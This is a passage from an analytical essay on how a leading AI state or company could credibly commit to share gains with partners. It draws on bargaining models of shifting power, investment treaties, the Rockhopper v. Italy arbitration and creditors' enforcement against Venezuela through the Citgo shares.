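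Both the draft and the version published in 1994 present this as an extension of Vernon's obsolescing bargain. In the basic version of the model, however, the terms shift towards the host even though capital wears out within a year and none of it stays sunk. The shift is part of the contract and both sides expected it when they signed, so some bargains that appear to be obsolescing may be working as planned.

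In practice, companies stage their investments. Thomas and Worrall cite Imperial Oil's Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada, which the company cancelled in 1981 after oil prices fell and the government introduced its National Energy Program. When Imperial resumed the project, it planned to invest in six stages. An executive explained, "We want to make sure the incentives are still there."

In Thomas and Worrall's contract, the party that takes the risk is paid first, and the party that could cheat waits for its reward. A sharing promise usually reverses this order, so the partner takes the risk and also waits. A partner following the model would hand over its chips or data in stages, demand payment early, and save its most valuable contribution for last, though the leader may be too short of money to agree.

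Their result also depends on the host never learning to run the business alone. They say the analysis would not change much if the host could use a less efficient technology. A leader that overtakes the partner altogether is a more serious problem, because its reward for waiting is the partner's future contributions, which it would no longer want.

Threatening to withdraw completely has a further weakness, which Thomas and Worrall illustrate with a case from 1963. The United States cut off aid to Sri Lanka after it nationalised the facilities of several American oil companies. Having lost the aid, Sri Lanka had nothing further to lose, and it nationalised virtually all the remaining petroleum marketing facilities.

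### When power shifts too fast to bargain

An investor that distrusts a host country can decline to invest, but a state that distrusts a rising rival may go to war. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out when a rising state can promise enough to prevent that war.

Suppose a leader and a rival divide 1,000 a year forever, which is worth 10,000 at a discount factor of δ = 0.9. A war would destroy a fifth of that and give the winner the remaining 8,000. The leader would have a 30% chance of winning a war today, so the rival can expect 5,600 from attacking. To keep the peace, the leader must offer the rival at least that much.

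If the leader's chance of winning will rise to 50% next year, the leader will then be able to get 4,000 by fighting, so nobody will believe a promise to accept less. That leaves 6,000 for the rival from next year on, worth 5,400 today. The leader can add the whole of this year's 1,000, for a total of 6,400, which the rival accepts.

If the leader's chance of winning will rise to 80%, it will be able to get 6,400 by fighting, which leaves 3,600 for the rival. The best credible offer is now worth only 4,240, so the rival attacks. The leader is willing to promise more, but it cannot commit to keeping that promise later, and the resulting war destroys 2,000.

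Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails if power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides have to divide minus the sum of what each could secure by acting alone. If the same rise in power were spread over many years, a deal might be possible every year. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell, 2004) shows that large, rapid shifts rule out every efficient outcome in a wide class of such games, including models of coups, inefficient government policies and wars.

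The rule is closely related to δL ≥ s. A leader that breaks its sharing promise can secure 1,000 − L a year without the partner. As L falls, the leader can secure more income alone, so the most it can credibly promise to share falls. The partner could respond without going to war by keeping its own AI programme running or selling its chips to a competitor. Either might cost it money but would protect it from depending on the leader.

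A partner may even turn down a profitable deal because it would make the leader stronger. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* calls this a political commitment problem and distinguishes it from ordinary hold-up. Suppose an investor can spend 10 this year to raise next year's income from 100 to 150, and whoever holds power next year takes all of it. If the investor has a 50% chance of holding power whether or not it invests, spending 10 raises its expected income from 50 to 75. If investing cuts that chance to 30%, its expected income falls from 50 to 45, and it has also spent the 10. A country that supplies chips to a rival's AI programme could face the same choice.

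Powell doubts that this mechanism operates often. It requires a very large shift in power, and a side that sees one coming can usually offset it by spending more on its own power. The best statistical evidence he cites comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose control lock in their policies. He considers this evidence of limited relevance to places with weak institutions, where power does not depend on a few seats in a legislature. AI might produce larger and faster shifts than those in the historical record, but that is a forecast about the technology and cannot be confirmed or refuted with Powell's mathematics.

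In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons. A state can answer better surveillance with decoys, random movements and other ways of delivering warheads, and its attacker cannot test a disarming strike in advance. If Fearon is right, L never falls to zero where a nuclear state's survival is at stake. L could still fall close to zero for an unpaid dividend, since few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over money.

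### Penalties, gestures and changing intentions

Unlike the models so far, Patell and Guest's models include a rival that does not know what the leader wants. The leader, a state on course for a decisive strategic advantage, is either restrained and gains nothing from dominating others, or aggressive and gains V. It first sends a costly signal of restraint. The rival then decides whether to attack, which would reduce both sides' payoffs by c. If the rival does not attack, the leader obtains the advantage for certain and chooses whether to use it. Patell and Guest assume that the rival's worst outcome is domination, which is worse for it than war. They also assume at first that the leader's character does not change.

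Suppose V is 100 and c is 50, and that the rival attacks if it sees no signal.

A leader ties its hands when it accepts a penalty, such as public disgrace, that it will suffer only if it breaks its word. The penalty deters an aggressive leader only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination, which is 100 in this model. Restrained and aggressive leaders both accept such a penalty and then keep their word, so the rival cannot tell from this which type it faces, but it no longer needs to know.

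A cost that the leader pays immediately, whatever it does later, does not show whether the leader is restrained or aggressive. A restrained leader would pay up to 50 to avoid the war, and an aggressive one would pay up to 150 (the cost of the war plus the gain from domination), so an aggressive leader would accept any such cost that a restrained one would. The same is true of costs that the leader keeps paying for years regardless of its conduct, such as the upkeep of a foreign base.

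Patell and Guest also consider collateral, which the leader puts up in advance and recovers if it keeps its word. Like a penalty, the collateral must be worth at least V. Unlike a reputational penalty, it works even if voters and foreign governments do not care about the breach.

They found one exception to the rule that signals cannot separate the two kinds of leader. An aggressive leader might be so afraid of a rival catching up that it would rather fight early than hold an advantage it could not use. With the numbers above, a penalty of 150 would make such a leader refuse to commit itself, while a restrained leader would accept. The refusal would reveal the leader's intentions, but only if it preferred war to living under the penalty.

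Patell and Guest then let the leader's character change. Suppose a restrained leader turns aggressive with probability p before it gains its advantage. If the rival would lose 500 from domination and 50 from war, it refrains from war only if p is at most 50/500, or 10%. This limit applies when the penalty is too small to deter the leader once it has turned aggressive. A penalty of 100 deters a leader that would gain 100 from domination, whether it was always aggressive or became so recently. Changing intentions are dangerous because a new government may expect to gain 200 from domination when the old one expected to gain 100 or nothing.

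An ordinary partner can accept much worse odds. If it gives up chips worth 10 for a promised 30, it comes out ahead on average as long as its chance of being paid is better than one in three. But Patell and Guest's restrained leader gains nothing from breaking its promise, which is hard to imagine when the promise is about money. Even a benevolent leader that stops paying has 300 more to spend each year, perhaps on causes it considers better than the partner's.

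The results are bleakest because Patell and Guest make a worst-case assumption about power, which they also relax. A real rival would be unsure whether AI can confer a decisive advantage at all, whether this leader will get one, and whether it would use one to dominate. If the rival gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, it sees a 12.5% chance of domination and attacks, because that is above the 10% limit. Measures that lowered the last probability to 40% would bring the total down to 10%, enough for the rival to hold back.

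Uncertainty about who will lead can also make both sides want to share. Forethought imagines two powers that each have 10 units of resources and an even chance of ending up with either 10,000 or 1. If each cares about proportional gains, so that going from 10 to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000, it would value the gamble no more than a guaranteed 100. Agreeing to split the 10,000 would give each of them 5,000. Once one side is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to agree, which is an argument for negotiating early. Even after an early agreement, the eventual winner would still be tempted to keep all 10,000.

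### Four kinds of device

The model's terms suggest a way to sort the mechanisms that could hold a leader to its promise. These mechanisms differ in what stops the leader from breaking the promise, so they fail in different ways as the leader grows stronger.

| Kind of device | Why the leader keeps its promise | When the device fails |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced by a third party | A court, tribunal or group of states would penalize a breach | The leader becomes too strong to penalize |
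| Enforced by the partner | The partner would withdraw something the leader needs | The leader learns to do without it |
| Enforced by collateral | The leader would lose an asset it values | The gains from breach outgrow the asset, or the leader can take it back |
| Removal of the option to breach | The leader no longer has the means to break its promise | The leader finds or builds a way round the restriction |

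Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, listed reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as ways to make commitments. A contract normally needs a third party to enforce it. Reputation works because the partner and others might refuse to deal with the leader after a broken promise. Delegation and hardware can take the decision away from the leader.

In the model, a fine of 1,200 that the leader is certain to pay has the same effect as collateral of 1,200. However, somebody has to collect the fine after the breach, when the leader may be at its strongest. States have sometimes made penalties more automatic to reduce this problem. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a participant could report a serious violation and UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Governments still had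 to be strong enough to apply the sanctions.

A promise is easiest to enforce when neither side gets far ahead. Forethought suggests that two great powers could agree to grow in proportion, and that each would retaliate if the other grew too fast. In the model, this means that both sides agree to keep L high. The agreement would hold only if each side could observe the other's strength, each cared enough about future cooperation, and no single act of cheating could be decisive. The third condition is the hardest to guarantee, since a technical breakthrough could give one side a decisive lead before the other noticed.

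Removing the option to breach avoids the need for a large enough penalty. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. A leader could, for example, build AI systems that refuse to help dominate other countries even when their operators order it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using restrictions built into AI hardware to assure states that a rival's AI will not upset the balance of power or undermine their nuclear deterrents.

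Patell and Guest list several obstacles. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Other states would have to confirm both that the known systems are restricted and that no secret ones exist. An unrestricted invention, such as a new material or manufacturing method, could also help the leader dominate, and a restricted system might help build an unrestricted successor.

Foreclosure suits a promise of restraint better than a promise to share, because a chip might block a forbidden use but cannot make a government hand over 300 a year. The closest equivalent for sharing is to transfer the asset itself early. For instance, the leader could give the partner its own copy of the model, which the leader could not take back by refusing the next payment.

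## What investment treaties and arbitration do

Investment treaties are the largest attempt so far to give foreign investors a way to enforce their claims against a government. A state that signs one usually agrees to let investors from the other country bring claims against it before a panel of arbitrators outside its own courts. This procedure is called investor-state arbitration, and the panel's binding decision, usually for a sum of money, is called an award. In the campaign report *ISDS vs. the Climate* (2026), Perrone, Sullivan and Changoe count more than 2,600 trade and investment agreements that provide for such arbitration. Many poor countries signed these treaties while campaigning at the United Nations against the compensation rule they contain.

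### Why states signed what they had voted against

The rule dates from 1938, when US Secretary of State Cordell Hull responded to Mexico's confiscation of American-owned farmland and oil properties. He wrote that no government may expropriate private property without "prompt, adequate and effective" payment. Mexico replied that no generally accepted rule required a state to pay for expropriations of a general kind, either immediately or later.

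Guzman (1998), in *Why LDCs Sign Treaties That Hurt Them*, describes how the Hull rule lost its standing as customary law once former colonies could vote at the UN. In 1973 the General Assembly resolved, by 108 votes to 1 with 16 abstentions, that each state may determine how much compensation it pays and in what form. A charter adopted the next year sent disputes over compensation to the courts of the state that had taken the property. Neither resolution was binding, but customary international law depends on what states generally do and believe they must do. After these votes, nobody could plausibly say that most states felt bound by the Hull rule.

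West Germany and Pakistan signed the first bilateral investment treaty (BIT) in 1959, and by the mid-1970s West Germany had more than 40. By July 1996 there were 1,010 BITs, most of them between a rich country and a poor one. These treaties restored the Hull rule's requirement of full compensation for expropriation and added arbitration, which the rule had never included. Guzman rejects the idea that poor countries had simply changed their minds about the Hull rule, because they were signing BITs during the same period in which they voted against it at the UN.

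His explanation starts from time inconsistency, which he calls dynamic inconsistency. In his example, a company spends $60 million to build a plant that costs another $10 million to run. Once the plant is built, the host can withdraw the priority access to water and power that it promised, which cuts revenue from $100 million to $85 million. The host can still take up to $75 million in tax before the company closes the plant. A company that foresees this may decide not to invest.

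A bilateral investment treaty (BIT) lets the host make a promise that the company believes. Each country gains by signing one, whatever its neighbours do. If they haven't signed, it attracts investment that would otherwise have gone to them, and if they have, it needs a BIT to keep up. Once they have all signed, however, they compete by offering tax breaks and lax regulation that investors can now rely on. If the competition is fierce enough, the winning country gives away everything it hoped to gain from the investment. Without enforceable promises, poor countries would attract less investment but keep more of the gain from each project. Guzman concludes that BITs make the world richer but probably make developing countries as a group poorer. It was rational for these countries to vote together against the Hull rule and then individually sign treaties that restored it.

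This account assumes that governments knew what they were signing, but Jandhyala, in *Why Do Countries Commit to ISDS for Disputes with Foreign Investors?*, cites evidence that many did not. In the 1990s governments signed about 100 BITs a year, often as a photo opportunity for a visiting dignitary. When a Swiss investor brought the first claim against Pakistan, the attorney general had to look up "BITs" on Google, and the government had to ask Switzerland for a copy of the treaty. But Cho, Kim and Lee (2016), in *Credibility, preferences, and bilateral investment treaties*, found that among states that badly wanted foreign investment, those whose courts had the least credibility were the most likely to sign, which looks deliberate. Some governments probably weighed the decision to sign, while others copied them.

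Guzman's argument depends on competition among the countries making promises. If several AI leaders competed for the same chips or electricity, each would have reason to offer partners terms that an outsider could enforce. A single leader would have much less reason to do so, and partners competing to supply it might bid down their own shares.

### What a BIT contains

Most BITs are very similar. The American model treaty of 1992, which Guzman describes, defines investment broadly enough to include land, factories, shares, debts, intellectual property, licences and contracts. A foreigner who owned shares in an AI company could therefore qualify. A partner with a contractual right to part of the company's income might also qualify, if that right was associated with an investment in the leader's territory. A state that held back its own AI programme would have no claim, because restraint is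 not an asset in another country.

**Expropriation and compensation.** Treaties let the host take an investment only for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process, and on payment of "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation, a standard known as the Hull rule. These conditions also cover indirect takings, such as rules that make a business worthless without taking it from its owner. Because contracts count as investments, Guzman thinks a host may also owe full compensation for breaking one.

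**Fair and equitable treatment** requires the host to treat the investor decently by an international standard, even if it treats its own companies worse. A government can breach this clause without taking the investor's property, for example by going back on assurances that the investor reasonably relied on. The wording is so vague that tribunals have had trouble applying it consistently. Two further promises require the host to treat the investor at least as well as it treats local companies and investors from any third country.

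**Free transfer of funds.** The investor may move profits and the proceeds of a sale out of the country without delay. Without this obligation, a government could let a foreigner earn a share of the profits and then stop the money from leaving.

Under an umbrella clause, the host state promises to honour the obligations it has entered into towards investors. Breaking a contract with an investor then also breaches the treaty, and the investor can take the dispute to an international tribunal. The American model treaty achieves much the same result through its definition of investment. The umbrella clause may be the most useful provision for a sharing promise, since the promise would probably be a contract.

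**Consent to arbitration.** A tribunal can rule on a claim against a state only if the state has agreed to arbitration. In most modern bilateral investment treaties, each state agrees in advance to arbitrate claims from any investor the treaty covers. The usual forum is the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. If the state later refuses to take part, the tribunal can decide the case without it.

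The American model treaty prohibits performance requirements, including demands that an investor transfer technology or buy local inputs. This could work against a partner in an AI deal, because a country bound by such a clause could not make the leader's company share AI know-how in return for permission to build a data centre.

### One claim, from filing to award

The case of Rockhopper, a British oil company, shows what a claim involves. In 2014 Rockhopper paid €36 million for the company that had discovered Ombrina Mare, an oil field off Italy's Adriatic coast. Local protests had led Italy to ban new offshore drilling in 2010, but a 2012 law exempted projects already in progress. In August 2015 the government approved the project's environmental assessment. Ten regional councils then called for a referendum that would have covered the exemption, and parliament abolished the exemption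 in December. In January 2016 Rockhopper received a letter refusing it permission to produce oil.

Rockhopper filed its claim at ICSID in 2017 under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments among many countries much as a BIT does between two. The company appointed one arbitrator, Italy appointed another, and a third presided.

Italy first argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, according to IISD's *ICSID tribunal finds that Italy committed an unlawful expropriation*. It said that the treaty did not apply to disputes between an EU member state and an investor from another member state, as Britain then was, and that the dispute had already been before Italian courts. The tribunal rejected both objections. On the second, it found that the court case had concerned a different question about an environmental permit.

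The tribunal then considered whether Italy had expropriated anything. An Italian decree gave the ministry fifteen days after environmental approval to grant a production concession, so the tribunal found that Rockhopper had a right to the concession before parliament acted. Italy argued that a business that had never started could not be expropriated, and that a state may protect the environment without paying for it. The tribunal answered that Italy had taken the right to the concession, not a working business, and had already settled the environmental question when it approved the project.

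Rockhopper asked for €275 million in compensation, based on a forecast of the field's future cash flows. Italy valued the field at €13 million, based on market evidence such as the price Rockhopper had paid. The tribunal chose €184 million, which was Rockhopper's own estimate from before the purchase, when it had no reason to exaggerate. That was about five times what Rockhopper had paid for the whole company. In August 2022 the tribunal ordered Italy to pay the €184 million, plus interest and almost €7 million towards decommissioning.

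A state cannot appeal an ICSID award because it thinks the tribunal got the law wrong, but it can ask a separate committee to annul the award on narrow grounds. Italy did so, and the committee unanimously annulled the award in June 2025. According to Climate Case Chart, a database of climate lawsuits, it did this because one arbitrator had failed to make a disclosure, which had nothing to do with whether Italy had acted lawfully. Rockhopper had bought insurance against annulment. IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026) reports that the company was due €31 million under the policy and filed a new claim. More than ten years after the refusal, the two sides are starting again before a second tribunal, which a former head of ICSID will chair, according to IISD's *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission*.

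*ICSID-2026*, an article in the Ukrainian newspaper Ekonomichna Pravda, reports that ICSID handled a record 363 cases in its 2026 financial year and that tribunals awarded no compensation in 70% of the cases they decided. Many of those claims may have been weak, so an investor's odds after a flagrant breach should be better. But even if a leader paid every award against it, which some states do not, a 30% chance of a fine of 1,200 would deter it no more than collateral of 360. Tribunals would also struggle to value a share of future AI profits. In Rockhopper's case the two sides' figures differed by a factor of 21, even though the dispute was about oil, which has a market price.

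### Clauses that freeze the law and clauses that outlast the treaty

An investor can also seek protection in its own contract with the host. Under a stabilisation clause, the host promises that later laws will not apply to the project, or that it will compensate the investor for what they cost. Mongolia authorised such clauses in 1997, before it introduced its windfall tax. An AI partner might want a similar clause, because a leading state could let a company promise partners 10% of its profits and later tax away most of those profits. The company would then keep its promise while paying out very little.

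Lawyers disagree about how much such a contract is worth without a treaty behind it. Guzman thought investors should assume it was worth little, and cited two specialists, Thomas Wälde and George Ndi, who considered the legal status of stabilisation clauses unsettled. *Bilateral Investment Treaties, Credible Commitment, and the Rule of (International) Law* (Yackee 2008) calls this view mistaken. Yackee argues that tribunals have long been willing to enforce investment contracts against states, and that an award under a contract is as enforceable as one under a BIT. If Yackee is right, a partner large enough to negotiate its own contract can get most of what a BIT offers, but smaller investors, who have no contract with the state, would still need the treaty.

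A survival clause protects investors if the state leaves the treaty and then breaks its promise. It keeps the treaty in force for a number of years after the state leaves, but only for investments made before then.

Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty on 1 January 2016, four weeks before it refused Rockhopper's application and a year or more before Rockhopper filed its claim. Ciarb's *Case note*, from a professional body for arbitrators, explains that the treaty still applied because one of its clauses protects existing investments for 20 years after a withdrawal. Rockhopper had invested in 2014, so it was covered until 2036. The tribunal did not discuss the clause directly, but it applied the treaty to Italy despite the withdrawal.

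In November 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland asked the European Commission to coordinate ending the investment treaties that 17 EU members still have with Russia. The four argue that the treaties can undermine sanctions, according to *The Baltic Treaty Challenge* (Teige, 2026). Where a treaty has a survival clause, Russian investors could keep their protection for years after a country withdraws unilaterally.

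A survival clause would suit a sharing promise well, because an AI leader would be most tempted to leave a treaty just as the gains arrived. The clause would still protect what the partner contributed before the leader left, but not anything it supplied afterward. It would not help the partner collect from a leader that ignored an arbitration award.

### Whether treaties bring in more investment

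If BITs make a host's promises believable, investors should put more money into countries that sign them. Researchers have tested this many times, with very different results.

The early studies Yackee summarises disagree about whether bilateral investment treaties (BITs) increase foreign investment. Neumayer and Spess reported in 2005 that developing countries that signed large numbers of BITs could expect their share of foreign investment to nearly double. In the same year, Salacuse and Sullivan estimated that a BIT with the United States brought a developing country another $1 billion a year in foreign investment. But Hallward-Driemeier had found little or no effect in 2003, and Tobin and Rose-Ackerman found that BITs might even reduce investment in high-risk countries.

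These studies may have disagreed because they counted every BIT alike, including those that did not let investors go to arbitration. Yackee read and coded nearly 1,000 treaties between the 18 largest capital-exporting countries and the rest of the world, separated out the ones that guaranteed arbitration, and followed investment over time. Even these strong treaties showed no clear link with investment.

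He suggests several reasons. Executives may not know that the treaties exist. In a small 1976 survey, only 16% were familiar with ICSID, and 4% thought it gave adequate protection. Those who do know cannot predict how a tribunal will interpret the treaties' vague promises. And a host country that wants more investment already has a reason to treat its current investors well, because investors talk to each other.

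Later studies that also distinguish between treaties contradict him. Walter (2017), in *Do Bilateral Investment Treaties Attract Foreign Direct Investment?*, scored 1,676 BITs by the strength of their dispute settlement provisions and found that stronger provisions were associated with more investment. Desbordes, in *A Granular Approach to the Effects of Bilateral Investment Treaties*, found a large positive effect for BITs that give investors access to arbitration.

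*Contracting with Whom?* (Bauerle Danzman 2016) examines whether the effect of bilateral investment treaties (BITs) depends on the type of investment. A power station or water network cannot move, the government is often its customer or sets its prices, and politicians can win votes by attacking the project. A clothing factory that exports its goods needs much less from the state, so BITs should matter more for infrastructure. In data on 114 developing countries from 1985 to 2011, each additional BIT that guaranteed arbitration was associated with 12% to 31% more private investment in infrastructure, depending on the statistical method, though the increase shrank as a country signed more of them. BITs without the guarantee had no detectable effect on infrastructure investment, and neither kind had a detectable effect on total foreign investment.

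Her figures have weaknesses. They include some local investors, whom BITs do not protect. They are also totals for each country, so they do not show whether the extra money came from the countries that had signed the treaties. But the record of disputes supports her reasoning. By the end of 2014, 62% of ICSID cases concerned infrastructure, including oil, gas and mining, while 13% came from a category that includes manufacturing.

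The largest review, *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?* (Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki, 2020), is less encouraging. It pooled 2,107 estimates from 74 studies, converting each into a partial correlation, which measures how closely treaties and investment move together when a study's other variables are held constant. The overall effect was so small that Brada and colleagues treat it as zero. They also found signs that studies with positive results are more likely to be published. An earlier review of 40 studies, *Economic Impact of Investment Agreements* (Bellak, 2015), found the same bias. According to Brada and colleagues, a BIT appeared to raise investment by 4% to 13% on average before Bellak corrected for the bias, but after the correction it appeared to raise annual inflows by only 2.3%.

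An average near zero is compatible with a real effect on infrastructure, because a treaty that brings a few more power stations and no more factories may barely change the total. Brada and colleagues say the true effect could be positive and that current methods may be too imprecise to find it. But the bias they found is a reason to treat the 12% to 31% estimate cautiously until others have reproduced it.

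Most of these studies have to account for governments choosing when to sign. A country may sign a BIT because it is already opening up to investors, or because investors are avoiding it. Treaty terminations offer a cleaner test, and the largest example is India, which began ending its BITs en masse in 2016 after a series of costly claims. The date each treaty could end depended largely on its original date and minimum term, not on how much the partner country was investing at the time. *The effects of India's bilateral investment treaties termination* (Kotyrlo and Kalachyhin, 2023) treated this as a natural experiment and found that investment from the affected countries fell significantly.

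Public Citizen, an American advocacy group that opposes investor-state arbitration, used official statistics for India, Ecuador, Bolivia, South Africa and Indonesia to reach the opposite conclusion. In more than half the cases, investment from the former treaty partner rose after the treaty ended. But these counts don't show whether investment would have risen even more if the treaty had stayed. Part of the fall in the Indian result may be due to rerouting, since a multinational can often send its money through a subsidiary in a country that still has a treaty. Rerouting would still mean that investors valued the protection enough to seek it elsewhere.

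How well a BIT works may also depend on the other signatory. Lee and Johnston argue that BITs attract more investment when the investor's home state is rich and influential, because investors expect it to make the host comply. Arbitration was supposed to make such pressure unnecessary. In the mid-twentieth century, for example, American sugar companies persuaded the US government to cut Cuba's sugar quota over land reforms, which pushed Cuba closer to the Soviet Union. A tribunal would have let the US government stay out of the dispute. But Jandhyala reports that access to arbitration makes no substantial difference to how often home governments intervene. She also cites research showing that a country facing an ICSID claim loses investment from others. A host state that needs foreign capital will fear both pressure from home governments and the loss of investment. An AI leader that had outgrown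 its partners would have little reason to fear either, so the Indian and infrastructure results probably overstate what a treaty could do for its partners.

### Holding to the contract or adjusting it

Private power plants are the kind of investment for which BITs should matter most. *Political Economy of International Infrastructure Contracting*, part of the same Stanford research as *The Obsolescing Bargain Redux*, covers newly built plants in developing countries. Their investors were usually foreign and often had local partners. Long contracts with a state utility were common, so having one cannot explain much of the wide variation in results.

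Erik Woodhouse weighs formal contracts against flexible management as ways of dealing with the risk. Suppose a utility has agreed to pay an investor's power plant in dollars for electricity, while its customers pay in local money, and the local currency loses half its value. The utility's price for electricity doubles in local money, but its income does not. An investor that insists on the contract may win an award that the utility cannot pay, and will antagonize the government on which the plant depends. A more flexible investor could accept a lower price for a few years in return for a longer contract.

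Flexibility hurts the partner when the leader can pay but would rather not, because a leader that expects its partner to settle for less has little reason to pay in full. A partner can safely be flexible if it still has something to withhold and can tell a leader in real difficulty from one that is testing it, which requires access to the leader's accounts.

### The objection that treaties lock in bad deals

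Critics object that investment treaties constrain governments, which is also what makes the treaties useful to investors. Perrone and colleagues note that companies have sued governments for putting health warnings on cigarettes and for reversing a failed privatisation of water services. Often the threat of a claim is enough to make a government weaken or drop a law, an effect they call "regulatory chill". Poorer countries face most of the claims, and most of the investors who bring them come from a few rich countries. A survival clause extends the burden to later governments and to voters who were children when the treaty was signed.

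The Rockhopper award gives this objection some support. IISD criticises the tribunal for sidestepping the environmental concerns behind Italy's decision and for basing damages on the forecast profits of a field that had never produced oil. The arbitrator appointed by Italy wrote separately that, given the history of protest, Rockhopper could hardly have expected a positive answer.

Defenders of investment treaties can reply that if a government could revise a promise whenever it regretted it, the promise would be worth nothing to investors, and they would not invest in the first place. Tribunals generally award money rather than strike down laws, so a state can still change course if it pays compensation. States can also write narrower treaties. In 2015 India introduced a model treaty that gives investors fewer rights, and it then ended most of its existing bilateral investment treaties (BITs).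 According to WilmerHale's *The India-Israel BIT* (2026), India's 2026 agreement with Israel is its first since that overhaul with a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

The reply works for a government that understood the treaty and gained investment it would not otherwise have had, but not for one like Pakistan's, which had no copy of what it had signed. It is also weak where the investment would have come anyway, which the near-zero average in the reviews suggests is common outside infrastructure.

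Both sides of an AI sharing deal could regret being bound. The leader's voters might object to paying a large share to a government that had since become a dictatorship. But the partner faces the greater danger. A poor country short of capital might commit its electricity or its citizens' data for decades in return for a small percentage, before anyone knows what either is worth. If it later tried to withdraw, the leader's companies could bring a claim against it, and an award is much easier to collect from a small state than from the leader.

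## Collecting from states that refuse, weak and strong

A tribunal can order a state to pay an investor, but it cannot enforce the order. If the state refuses, the investor must find a country where the state owns property, get a court there to recognize the tribunal's award, and then overcome the rules that protect foreign governments' property.

### From an award to money

The first step is recognition, in which a national court accepts the award as binding. Under the ICSID Convention of 1965, every member state must treat an ICSID award like a final judgment of its own courts. According to Global Law Experts (2026), a website for lawyers, judges are supposed to check only that the award is genuine. The duty covers only money, so if an AI leader cut off a partner's access to its models, foreign courts would have to enforce an award of damages but not an order to restore access.

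Most other awards fall under the New York Convention of 1958, which gives courts more reasons to refuse enforcement, such as an unfair procedure or a conflict with public policy. A court may also refuse if judges in the country where the arbitration was legally based have set the award aside. IISD's *ITN Issue 1, 2026* (2026) reports that a US court refused to enforce an award because a Swedish court had set it aside.

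The next obstacle is state immunity, which protects a state both from being sued and, separately, from having its property seized. Agreeing to arbitrate usually removes the first protection, although Cleary Gottlieb's *2026 Intl Arbitration Trends* reports that courts disagree about whether joining the ICSID Convention or the Energy Charter Treaty is enough. The second survives because the ICSID Convention leaves each country's rules on seizure unchanged. Most countries let creditors seize only property that the foreign state uses for business. Embassies, warships and usually central bank reserves are protected. In 2012 an affiliate of the American hedge fund Elliott, which held defaulted Argentine bonds, persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine naval training ship. Within three months, an international tribunal ordered its release.

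Much of what a state owns abroad belongs to state companies, and courts normally treat a company as separate from its government. A creditor has to prove that the government controls the company so closely that the two should count as one.

Under this rule, if a leading state broke a sharing promise it had made, its partner could not seize a private AI company's foreign data centres. If the company had made the promise, immunity would not protect those data centres. A company's promise is therefore easier to enforce than its government's, unless the government forbids the company to keep it.

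### How much states owe

Nobody publishes a complete record of which awards states pay, partly because many disputes end in confidential settlements. The largest recent estimate comes from the communications firm Thorndon, whose report is covered in City AM's *Governments owe $80bn in investor-state Arbitration losses*. Thorndon estimates that the number of unpaid arbitration debts rose 209% between 2022 and 2024, while their known value rose 31% to more than $83 billion.

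The value rose much more slowly than the number because a few huge debts dominate the total. Lavranos (2023), a specialist in investment law who tracks unpaid awards, put Russia's debt at $60.1 billion, Venezuela's at $7.1 billion and Spain's at $1.3 billion, about 2% of Russia's. Most of Russia's debt is owed to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. A year later, his index of non-compliance, which counts the number of unpaid awards as well as their value, ranked Spain first, ahead of Venezuela, Russia, Mexico and Argentina, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Spain Tops the Ranking as the Most Non-Compliant State*.

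These figures do not give a compliance rate, because they do not include the awards states have paid. The number of unpaid awards could rise because tribunals are issuing more awards. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *States Comply Less with Investment Treaty Arbitration Awards* (2023) reports that the number and value of unpaid awards almost doubled in a year, but Lavranos had only begun counting in 2022, so some of the increase may come from better counting. Both he and Thorndon, which sells publicity, argue that publicity helps investors get paid.

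Thorndon's report lists several reasons governments delay payment. Some want to wait until after an election, some lack the cash, and some refuse to pay. Venezuela ran short of money but still had a valuable asset that creditors could reach, whereas Spain has the money and resists paying.

### Venezuela and the Citgo shares

Citgo, the seventh-largest oil refiner in the United States, belongs to Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, through an American holding company. For an investor with an award against Venezuela, Citgo was a nearly ideal asset to collect from because it was large, commercial and within reach of independent courts.

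Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, won $1.2 billion from Venezuela in 2016 over a cancelled gold project. It sued in Delaware, where the holding company is registered. In 2018 Judge Leonard Stark found that Venezuela's government controlled PDVSA so closely that Crystallex could claim PDVSA's shares in the holding company. Other creditors joined, and Stark ordered an auction of the shares. According to BIC Magazine's *US judge approves bid from Elliott affiliate for Citgo*, 15 creditors claim nearly $19 billion for expropriations and unpaid debts. One is the American oil company ConocoPhillips, which left Venezuela in 2007 and holds an award that Menshenina (2026) puts at $8.4 billion.

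In November 2025 Stark chose a $5.89 billion bid from Amber Energy, another Elliott affiliate. He thought it offered the best combination of price and certainty of closing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elliott Affiliate’s $6 Billion Citgo-Shares Bid Wins Auction* (2025). The court's adviser had valued Citgo at about $13 billion, and Venezuela says it is worth more than $18 billion. At Amber's price, the creditors would recover less than a third of what they claim, and those at the back of the queue might get nothing, even though those at the front could be paid in full. Creditors could not pursue Amber for the rest, because it takes on none of Venezuela's debts, as Free Malaysia Today's *US judge authorises sale of Citgo parent’s shares to Elliott affiliate* (2025) reports.

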